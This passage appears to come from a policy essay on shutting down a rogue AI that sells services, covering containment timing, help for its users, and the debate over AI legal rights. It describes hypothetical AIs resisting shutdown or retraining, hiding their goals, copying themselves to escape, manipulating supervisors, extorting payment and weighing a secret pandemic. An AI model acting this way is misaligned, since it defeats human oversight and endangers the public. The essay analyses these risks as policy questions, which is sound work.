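Some indirect evidence suggests that this kind of help matters. Do and colleagues found that loneliness rose more among AI companion users when a company gave them no help with the change. But some of DMG's investors protested even though Colombia promised them refunds, so compensation may not win over people who think the scheme would have kept paying.

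The main danger is giving a rogue AI time to act. Wang's network shut down in July 2022, ten days after Krebs on Security identified Wang as its owner, and then returned as Cloud Router. By May 2024 the authorities had to seize new domains and services as well as the old ones. A rogue AI with a month's notice could copy itself or move its money. Containing the AI first and helping its users afterwards would therefore be safer, even if some of them had a difficult few days.

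A few users, such as a clinic that used the AI to check drug doses, might not be able to wait for a replacement. The government could let them use a copy on an isolated machine, with people checking its work, until they found another system. That copy might try to manipulate its supervisors, and eradication would not be complete until someone deleted it. Users would also have a reason to ask for more time whenever the deadline for deleting the copy approached.

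The government would have to decide who had acted in good faith. People who knew what they were dealing with would claim they hadn't known, and finding proof might take months. Officials could instead pay anyone who reported the AI and handed over their records within, say, two weeks of the announcement. This would reward some guilty people but also encourage the staff of front companies to talk.

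### Should AIs be able to trade lawfully?

Some beneficiaries could argue that trading with an AI makes everyone safer. Salib and Goldstein (2026) give the fullest case for this in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They propose giving human-level AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies do.

Salib and Goldstein start from current law, which treats an AI as the property of the company that made it. The company will want to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and a capable AI will expect this and have reason to resist. Their model is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. A law against switching AIs off wouldn't solve this, because an AI couldn't trust people to keep the law as the AI became more capable.

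Trade could make peace more valuable than war. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would get 40% of the total on average from war, so both should prefer a peaceful split that gives them more. Repeated trade makes peace even more valuable, since both sides gain from each deal.

People might have something to sell even if AIs became better than them at everything. An AI short of computing power could pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for work it valued more. But Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy might prefer to let people starve, because people need energy too.

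The incentive to keep the peace would also weaken as the AI grew stronger. If it had a 95% chance of winning a war that destroyed only 5% of resources, it could expect to end up with about 90% of the total by fighting (0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90). Salib and Goldstein admit that property rights could help a moderately powerful AI become this dangerous. They still expect rights to reduce the overall risk, because in their model such an AI would attack anyway without them. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that conflict is almost certain without rights.

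The proposal doesn't support leaving a rogue AI alone. Salib and Goldstein oppose a right for AIs to copy themselves without oversight, and suggest that the law could make AIs disclose how they use computing power. A rogue AI's customers could cite the proposal to ask for a law that let AIs trade, but it would be a poor defence of an AI that accepted no such duties.

The forum post *Consider granting AIs freedom* builds on an earlier version of the proposal. It argues that AIs will hide their real goals if revealing them leads to a shutdown. In the comments, its author imagines an AI about as capable as a person that only wants to make paperclips. Theft could get it switched off, but if it could own property, it could earn money and buy paperclips openly. The post says that rights and technical controls could work together, and it doesn't ask for unlimited freedom.

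Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was like giving burglars money so they wouldn't need to break in. Wherever the legal limits are set, an AI that would gain from breaking them will look for a way to do so. Byrnes imagines an AI that could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40% chance of being caught. Even if it lost everything when caught, its expected wealth would rise by 20% (0.6 × 2 = 1.2). Most people never consider such plans because they care what others think of them, and Byrnes doubts that AIs would share this motive.

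The post's author answered that people with very different values often live together peacefully under good institutions, and that wars between rational opponents usually result from failed bargaining. Byrnes replied that the bargain might amount to extortion, with the AI demanding payment for not causing harm.

Byrnes has the stronger argument about a particular rogue AI. An AI with harmless aims would deliver good translations and pay its staff on time, but so would one that was saving money for an attack. Two years of satisfied customers would show that honest trade had suited the AI so far, but not what it would do if it found a better option. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that even if people can satisfy many of an AI's wants, it may still seek more resources because of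 one they can't satisfy.

Other writers look for a compromise. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends satisfying AI preferences that are easy to satisfy, as long as nobody has caught the AIs behaving dangerously. Another reply to the forum post suggests paying AIs while making it hard for them to misuse their access, much as a bank pays its tellers while guarding against theft. Both proposals are for AIs that a developer still controls, so they might help prevent an AI from going rogue but would be difficult to apply to one that had already escaped.

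Rights could also make eradication illegal. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs should have an inalienable right to own their weights and the computing power they need to exist. It considers the objection that a superintelligent AI might accept this arrangement only at first, and answers partly that AIs would want protection from one another. But a government that recognised such a right could hardly delete every copy of an AI. Critics including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari fear that AI rights would make it harder to switch AIs off. Alexander and Simon reply that a government could still lawfully suspend an AI with rights, but they concede that permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

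*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a more limited way for AIs to trade. An AI would run a registered company owned by identifiable people, and would need the company's digital certificate to make contracts or spend the company's money. Courts could seize the company's assets or close it. The proposal might make rogue services easier to spot, because banks and hosting firms could refuse to deal with an AI that had no certificate. A rogue AI could still find someone to pose as the owner.

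If registered AI companies became common and cheap, a rogue AI's customers could get most of the benefits of trading with an AI without defending one that nobody controlled. But the rogue AI's fronts and token holders would still have a lot to lose if it were shut down.
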